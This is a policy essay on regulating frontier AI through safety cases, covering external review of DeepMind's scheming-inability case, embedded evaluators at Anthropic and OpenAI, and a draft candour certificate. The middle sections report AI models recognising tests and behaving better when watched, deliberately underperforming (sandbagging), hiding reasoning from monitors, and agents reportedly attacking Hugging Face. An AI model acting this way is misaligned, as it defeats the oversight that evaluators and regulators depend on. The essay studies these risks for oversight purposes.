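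The April 2026 review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what people can find with almost no access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a team of six who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from what it had published.

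The company's argument was that a model can cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it has two abilities. It needs the stealth of the most skilled humans, and enough awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The reviewers praised the clarity of this argument, but several things that they needed to judge it were missing:

- a definition of "severe harm", for which they substituted their own, such as losses above $1 billion
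- a description of the system, including whether "the model" meant the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards
- an account of who would use it internally, which could have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- the hazard and risk analyses that normally support a safety case in other industries
- a statement of what would make the safety case invalid, though the company was working to improve some of the abilities that could undermine it.

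They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

The most important doubt was about the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases one bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone being stealthy. Both were accidents, which Google DeepMind's safety case did not set out to cover. But Google DeepMind also claimed in the safety case that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers found little more than an analogy to support this.

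The reviewers could find these faults because they were in the published argument or in documents that every safety case should have. They would notice a missing hazard analysis, for example, because other industries expect one. But if Google DeepMind had run another stealth test, on which the model did well, and left it out, nothing in the paper would have revealed the omission.

### When the model recognises the test

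Even complete disclosure by an AI developer can mislead. Many recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, the file will be reassuring even though the developer may have concealed nothing.

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. In 500 tests, the developer should expect to see about one case of misbehaviour instead of ten, with a 37% chance of seeing none. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the measured rate would settle at 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. An executive could still truthfully certify that the file contains every test result.

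Tests of ability have the same problem, because a model could do badly on purpose. METR had no good way to rule this out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it expected could easily recognise its tests. It used an automated monitor and human readers to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning, and found none in a limited sample. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier trials.

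Reading a model's reasoning works as a check only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. Training can discourage a model from recording certain thoughts, and METR had only OpenAI's word that OpenAI's training had not directly done so. METR's independent check therefore depended on a fact that only OpenAI knew.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed substantial reasoning about the test environment. METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator therefore cannot always treat fewer bad results as good news. More test reports would not be enough to tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, and METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

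Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for not relying on tests of a finished model. The model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), serious incidents can happen inside a company long before release, and safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an incident that a final test could not have caught.

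A duty of candour could require a developer to disclose some of the adverse information a reviewer needs on this point. For example, the developer may know that its model often remarks on being tested, or that it behaves differently in internal use. But if nobody at the company has compared the model's behaviour in tests and in internal use, a reviewer cannot learn from an assurance whether they differ.

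### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had already tried working on a developer's premises after the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site at OpenAI, and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That was too little time for three people to review all the material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which one of the reviewers described as often wrong or overconfident.

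On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

Anthropic was the first to give outside evaluators employee-level access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company hardware and office space. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference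 is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

OpenAI followed with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire, a laboratory that analyses their inner workings. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The terms of three of the arrangements at the two companies differ considerably:

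| Evaluator | Access | Talking to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
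| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, and it will report any requests OpenAI refuses and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company on behalf of its parent foundation's board, will receive the full, unredacted findings. This is better than a system card with selected excerpts, but a regulator would have to obtain the full version from OpenAI or the committee.

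METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the access that OpenAI has agreed to. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI conceded that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

Critics have focused on the evaluators' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and said that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Such messages proved what Boeing's pilots knew in the case against the company. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive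 conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Under its terms, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

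Unlike a candour attestation, this one works only if the evaluator has already heard the information. In the invented example, it could turn an engineer's remark about the two failed exercises into a statement by the company, but it could not reveal exercises that nobody had mentioned. The right to disclose a refusal is valuable because readers can draw conclusions from a disclosed refusal, which they could not do if the evaluator withdrew silently. But to request an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it has heard, and on a small team that may be enough to identify the person who said it.

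Employees may already be wary of talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from people who believe they could lose their jobs for talking.

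Evaluators may also have commercial reasons for caution. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but their relationship gives it more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR has.

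### Grades of assurance

Outside reviews now range from a two-week test to months inside the company, and someone reading the results may not notice the difference. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

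In 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed grading AI audits by the assurance they provide. The levels run from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels are more useful to a regulator than tiers of access because they indicate what the auditor could have detected. An evaluator given an employee's access for a week might still miss a deliberately hidden test.

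The invented figures used earlier for silent filings show how much reviewers' access could matter. If developers hide a quarter of their bad results, a system with no reported bad result has a 12.5% chance of being dangerous. If reviewers who read only the file uncover one in ten of the hidden results, and the developers then have to disclose them, the chance falls to 12.2%. If reviewers inside the company uncover six in ten, it falls to 10.7%. A regulator who knows only that an independent evaluator reviewed the system cannot tell which figure to use.

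## Should applicants have to certify candour, and what should the certificate say?

A regulator who approves AI safety cases should probably require a certificate of candour, mainly because of what the signatory has to do before signing it. Experiments with oaths suggest that the signature itself adds little. The wording matters a lot, because most objections are strong against a general promise to be candid but weaker against a list of facts that the regulator can check.

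### What a certificate would add

An applicant that leaves something out can often reply that nobody asked for it. David Safavian won an appeal with a version of this argument. In 2002 he was chief of staff of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property for the US government, when the lobbyist Jack Abramoff invited him on a golfing trip to Scotland. Safavian asked GSA's ethics officers whether he could accept the flight, but he did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two GSA properties. A jury convicted him of concealing that help, among other offences. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the D.C. Circuit overturned the concealment convictions because no law had required him to disclose it.

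Safavian's prosecutors had argued that anyone who starts talking to the government must disclose every relevant fact. The court refused to make people "choose between saying everything and saying nothing". It wanted a specific requirement to disclose specific information, so that people know in advance what the law forbids. It cited an earlier case in which a government form could create such a requirement. The developer in the invented example could defend its eight favourable red-team reports much as Safavian defended himself, but that defence would fail if a form had called for every exercise on the model.

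Prosecutors can sometimes win a conviction without a form, but a regulator would do better not to depend on that. *Less Isn't Always More* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2019) reports that a federal trial court in *United States v. Craig* found a duty to disclose in a voluntary submission, though Craig's acquittal meant that the appeal court would not soon settle the point. Prosecutors did convict Safavian, but only at a second trial on a new indictment, as Nitz and Damrau note.

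A certificate also gives people outside the regulator a statement to rely on. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024), investors had sued a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. The company had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, and its share price fell 41% after it announced a drop in storage contracts. The investors argued that securities rules required companies to disclose known trends of this kind. The Court held unanimously that breaking such a duty was not enough under the anti-fraud rule they had used, which covers half-truths but not pure silence. They had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

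If a developer certified that its list of exercises was complete, anyone entitled to sue over false statements could cite the certificate. The regulator needs the certificate less, because she can enforce a duty to disclose directly, as the Securities and Exchange Commission still can against companies like Macquarie.

Naming a person should also help investigators, because whoever signs ought to be able to explain how the company put its file together. A signature would not solve the wider problem, however. In *The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law*, Granik (2026) argues that accountability for corporate crime remains elusive because corporate and street crime fall under two distinct systems of criminal law.

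### A model from the English courts

None of the licensing regimes described earlier combines a search of the applicant's own records with a signed statement that the applicant has disclosed everything adverse. English commercial litigation comes close. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, requires each side to hand over documents it knows to be adverse, even without a court order. A document is adverse if it contradicts or materially damages the disclosing side's version of events, or supports the opponent's.

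A company counts as knowing about a document if anyone responsible for the events in dispute, or for running the case, knows about it. The company must also take reasonable steps to check with people who held such responsibility but have left. This is stricter than the American patent rule, under which Abbott could escape if the two men dealing with the patent office had never heard of the European briefs.

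The Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Certificate* is the form that a party signs. A person signing for a company should have confirmation from all the responsible people that they have provided every adverse document they know of. She states the limits of the search, lists what the company is withholding and why, and explains why she is the right person to sign. She also acknowledges that she can face proceedings for contempt of court if she signs a false certificate without honestly believing it.

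According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Mr Justice Smith ruled that a company's reasonable steps to check will invariably include asking fairly specific questions, both of people involved in the events and of senior figures. A signatory who only emailed the board to ask whether anyone knew of a problem would not meet that standard.

Two features of the English system would not suit an AI regulator. A lawyer with written authority may sign for a party, but may know only what the client has told him. Parties may also withhold privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, so a developer might commission its riskiest tests through its lawyers to keep the results from the regulator. English courts can tolerate this partly because the opposing party will look for gaps.

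### The objections

The simplest objection is that a certificate adds little to existing law. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived *Concealment--Failure to Disclose* explains that the federal law on false statements already covers concealment, and covers half-truths where there is a duty to speak. If a regulator's rules require applicants to volunteer adverse information, an omission may already be a crime. Courts want that duty to be specific, and a certificate can make it so, but so could a regulation. If the regulation listed everything that the certificate lists, the signature would add only a named person and a reason for that person to search for adverse information.

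Another worry is that lawyers will take over the wording, which Safavian's case also illustrates. He had told officials that Abramoff had no "business" with GSA, and he claimed that government contracts professionals use the word only for someone who has a contract. The D.C. Circuit held that the trial judge should have let an expert testify in support of this reading, since literal truth in the sense Safavian meant would have been a complete defence to two of the charges. AI developers use many words just as loosely. One team may call any attempt to break a model an "evaluation", while another uses the word only for finished tests of the final version.

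A drafter can define the terms and ask for lists instead of assurances. However, every definition excludes something, so a company that wants to hide a test can call it an exploratory session. A general clause covering anything else that matters would include the session, but it would be as vague as a promise of candour and could bring back the over-disclosure that burdened patent examiners.

Critics also predict that companies will use the signatory as a scapegoat. Lexchin recounts that John Braithwaite, an Australian researcher who wrote a 1984 book on the drug industry, interviewed two American executives whose job title was "vice-president responsible for going to jail". BioWorld's *Making CEOs the Scapegoat* objects instead to punishing a chief executive for the acts of thousands of employees in many countries, though it accepts punishing one who conceived or knowingly condoned an illegal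 scheme.

A regulator can meet BioWorld's complaint by limiting the signatory's liability to her own search and her own honesty. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) builds on Brent Fisse's principle that everyone responsible for a corporate offence should answer for it, including executives, parts of the company, auditors and other firms. A regulator who followed this principle would pursue whoever hid the exercises, as well as the designated prisoner who signed. But investigators have limited time, and the signatory is the easiest person to find. A company can also pay someone well to take the risk of signing.

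The hardest objection to answer is that staff will stop writing their doubts down. An engineer who knows that a regulator will read his memo, and that his boss has to sign for it, may raise the matter in conversation instead. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers write safety cases in a no-blame culture that accepts challenge as healthy. A regulator can encourage this by treating a long list of answered doubts as a sign of diligence and penalising only omissions.

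A regulator cannot control what happens in court after an accident, when a memo that managers dismissed can become evidence against the company. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) counts legal liability among the main obstacles to reporting, partly because it may also discourage testing. The paper suggests safe harbours that would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. Under a broad safe harbour, a developer could escape liability for a known danger by listing it. A narrow one could stop regulators from penalising a company for listing a danger while leaving it liable for how it dealt with that danger. A cautious manager would then still have some reason to discuss dangers informally instead of recording them.

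Under the US Constitution, companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, but individuals do, so a signatory who had helped to hide a test might argue that the certificate forces her to confess. The company could usually choose another signatory. The regulator could also promise not to use a truthful certificate against the person who signed it, much as British prosecutors cannot use the answers that safety inspectors compel. Neither solution works well in a small company where the person at fault is the only one who understands the tests.

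Requiring a certificate also raises the question of whether the government may compel companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. An applicant's confidential list of tests is much more factual than those reports. A clause on internal dissent comes closer to compelled opinion, so a challenger would probably start there. Courts have not yet had an AI certificate to rule on.

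### Would something else work better?

A duty of candour without a signature is the least burdensome alternative, and it is how the nuclear rule on complete and accurate information works. It avoids the argument about whether signatories become scapegoats, but no particular person has to question the red team before the company files, and the company can decide afterwards who was responsible. A duty alone makes most sense where the regulator has on-site inspectors who will ask the questions themselves.

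An auditor has less to gain from a favourable opinion than the developer does. Brundage (2026) starts from the problem that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A developer's own signature does not solve that problem. But an auditor can assess only what she has found or been given. Auditors of company accounts have managers sign a letter confirming that they have handed over all the relevant information. An AI auditor would want the same letter, so audits and candour certificates work better together.

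Liability after harm requires no new paperwork, but it depends on somebody suing. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that injured people may lack the information to bring a case. A victim of a pathogen, for example, would first have to discover that a model had helped to make it. Liability also comes too late for the harms that safety cases are supposed to prevent.

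Publishing a safety case would let anyone look for faults in it. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could review it only because the company had published it, and they favour some form of open review even where parts of the evidence stay confidential. But public readers cannot notice a test that nobody mentions, and a developer that published its two successful attacks would be making them available to attackers.

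New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report. They must also send the regulator confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026). The regulator can then compare what a company tells the public with what it files in private. Kolt and colleagues propose that governments receive everything, while other developers and independent experts see information about risks and safeguards but not about how a company trains its models.

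### An illustrative certificate

The six-clause draft below is an illustration that borrows from the English form and the licensing regimes. No regulator has adopted it, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to a particular country's law.

> Clause 1. Annex A lists every test of the dangers the regulator specified that the company, or anyone working for it, began on this system or an earlier version. It includes tests that were stopped, repeated, discarded or judged invalid. For each test it gives the date, the version and settings, who ran it, the result and, if the safety case does not rely on the test, the reason. If records no longer exist, it explains when and why the company lost them.

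The word "began" covers exercises that the developer abandoned, and "judged invalid" covers the faulty pilot. The settings matter because an AI system's capabilities and risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Regulators may learn little about the product from a test run without the usual tools.

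The annex would stay readable if it gave each test one line and grouped large batches of automated runs, with full reports available on request. The English rules also have a useful penalty, which bars a party from relying without permission on a document it failed to disclose on time. A similar rule would stop a developer from holding back a favourable test until the reviewer started asking questions.

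> Clause 2. Annex B lists every doubt about a step in the safety argument that staff or contractors have recorded or raised with a manager. For each doubt, it shows the company's response and whether the person who raised the doubt accepts that response. It also identifies the steps the company considers weakest.

This clause covers the engineer's memo and any disagreement of his that the company has dismissed. The company does not have to claim to have no doubts left. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that some uncertainty and doubt will remain in a typical safety case. An empty annex should make a regulator suspicious.

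The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted developers to assess the risk from each remaining doubt and explain why that risk was acceptable. They noted that the company had identified several defeaters of its own argument without doing either. They also thought reviewers should ask the developer which parts of the case it considers weakest, ideally after forming their own view of the weak points.

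> Clause 3. Annex C describes everything relevant to Annexes A and B that the company has not supplied in full. It gives the reason for this, the material's role in the safety argument, and the terms on which the regulator may inspect the material. The company has not omitted any test or test result from Annex A on grounds of confidentiality or legal privilege.

Developers have good reasons to restrict some material, such as a working method for extracting pathogen instructions. The regulator needs to know that the material exists and how much of the argument depends on it, so that she can decide whether to inspect it. The last sentence of the certificate lets the company protect its lawyers' advice but not a red-team exercise that its lawyers commissioned.

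> Clause 4. I put the questions in Annex D to everyone listed there, including contractors, those who ran the tests, built the safeguards or handled incidents, and people who have left those jobs. I attach their written answers. Annex D also describes the records searched on my instructions and the limits of the search.

The questions should be specific. "Which tests did you work on that are not in Annex A?" is harder to evade than "Do you know of any concerns?" If 50 people work on the model and each spends half an hour checking the annexes, that takes 25 hours of staff time, far less than the four person-months that six outsiders spent reviewing one safety case.

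> Clause 5. The company will correct this certificate within two working days after anyone listed in Annex D learns that it is wrong or incomplete. The signatory or a successor will sign it again on the day before approval and every six months afterwards.

The deadline comes from the American nuclear rule, but here it runs from when a listed person learns of the mistake, so managers cannot delay it by declining to call the information significant. The second signature is meant to catch statements that have gone out of date, as Boeing's description of the MCAS software had by the time the FAA relied on it.

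> Clause 6. My name and post are below. I had the authority to demand answers from everyone listed in Annex D and to delay this submission. I believe the annexes are complete. The company is responsible for their accuracy whether or not I knew of an error, and I am responsible for my inquiry and for the honesty of my belief.

Holding the company responsible for accuracy also fits the external reviewers' recommendation that the organisation itself should be the author of a safety case. The authority to delay filing matters because a signatory who finds a problem the night before may otherwise have to choose between signing and resigning.

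A regulator can test each clause, though some checks need much more access than others:

| Clause | Check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests | Compare Annex A with contractors' invoices and the largest runs in the computing logs | Invoices, and logs that an inspector can read on the premises |
| 2. Doubts | Ask staff, including some whom the company did not suggest, which of their doubts are missing | Private interviews; internal reviews and messages about the safety case |
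| 3. Withheld material | Inspect a random sample and judge whether the reasons hold | A secure room and inspectors with security clearance |
| 4. Inquiry | Ask some of the people in Annex D what the signatory asked them | Contact details, including those of former staff; the written answers |
| 5. Updates | Compare the dates of incidents and failed tests with the dates when the company reported them | Incident records and test logs after approval |
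| 6. Signatory | Look for an occasion when she delayed something or demanded an answer | Interviews, minutes and the company's reporting lines |

Checking the invoices for clause 1 and doing the interviews for clause 4 would take only days, so a small regulator could do both for every applicant and save the other checks for cases that look wrong. The certificate would still fail if a manager ran a test alone, kept no record and told nobody.

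### When the certificate is wrong

If the only sanction is severe, a regulator may never use it. BioWorld makes this point about excluding drug companies from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, because exclusion also hurts patients who need the drugs. Withdrawing an AI model that hospitals depend on would raise the same problem. Braithwaite argues for minimally sufficient deterrence, and the English courts work similarly. A judge can order a party to revise its certificate, search again or explain itself in a witness statement, and can then impose costs or treat a failure to comply as contempt.

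A ladder for AI applicants might have these steps:

1. The company corrects an honest error before the regulator relies on it, and pays no penalty.
2. The regulator orders a new search and a revised certificate at the company's expense, and stops reviewing the application until she has both.
3. The regulator fines a company that was careless, and may restrict who can use the system.
4. The regulator suspends or withdraws approval.
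5. The regulator refers deliberate concealment to prosecutors and bars those responsible from signing again.

The regulator should not take the steps in strict order, because withdrawal and prosecution have different grounds. Withdrawal depends on whether the safety argument still holds, so even an honest omission can justify it if the missing test refutes the main claim. Prosecution depends on what somebody knew and intended, so it may be right even when the hidden result turns out to be a false alarm.

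Companies that report themselves should pay less, and *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how much less. In the earlier deterrence example, a developer gains $50 million by hiding a bad result and has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $500 million, so its expected penalty is $50 million. If the regulator charges a company that confesses slightly less than $50 million, confessing is cheaper than risking the fine, and companies are still deterred almost as strongly from hiding results. The regulator also saves the cost of catching those who confess.

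The calculation assumes that the company confesses before it knows whether anyone will catch it. If it could wait until a journalist started asking questions and still claim the discount, it would pay $50 million only one time in ten, or $5 million on average, and come out $45 million ahead. The discount therefore has to expire quickly, and before anyone else is close to finding the omission.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, in its present form since 2000, has conditions of this kind. A company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before the agency or an outsider would probably have found it. It must normally correct the violation within 60 days. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify. If a violation qualifies, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, or reduces that part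 by 75% if the company did not find the violation through a systematic audit. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law. In the example that would be $50 million, about the same as the charge in Kaplow and Shavell's calculation.

Leniency is harder to justify for someone who knowingly signed a false certificate than for a company that finds a leaking pipe. But a new head of safety who must sign the next certificate within six months may discover that her predecessor hid two failed exercises. If the company faces the full sanction whether or not it confesses, her colleagues will press her to keep quiet. The regulator could reduce the company's fine for a prompt confession, protect the new signatory, and leave the predecessor to face prosecution.

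Fines deter only companies that can pay them. For a voluntary reporting scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. A regulator could ask applicants for a similar deposit and keep it if a certificate proved false. This would work best for smaller developers that could never pay a $500 million fine, although a large enough deposit might also keep them from applying.
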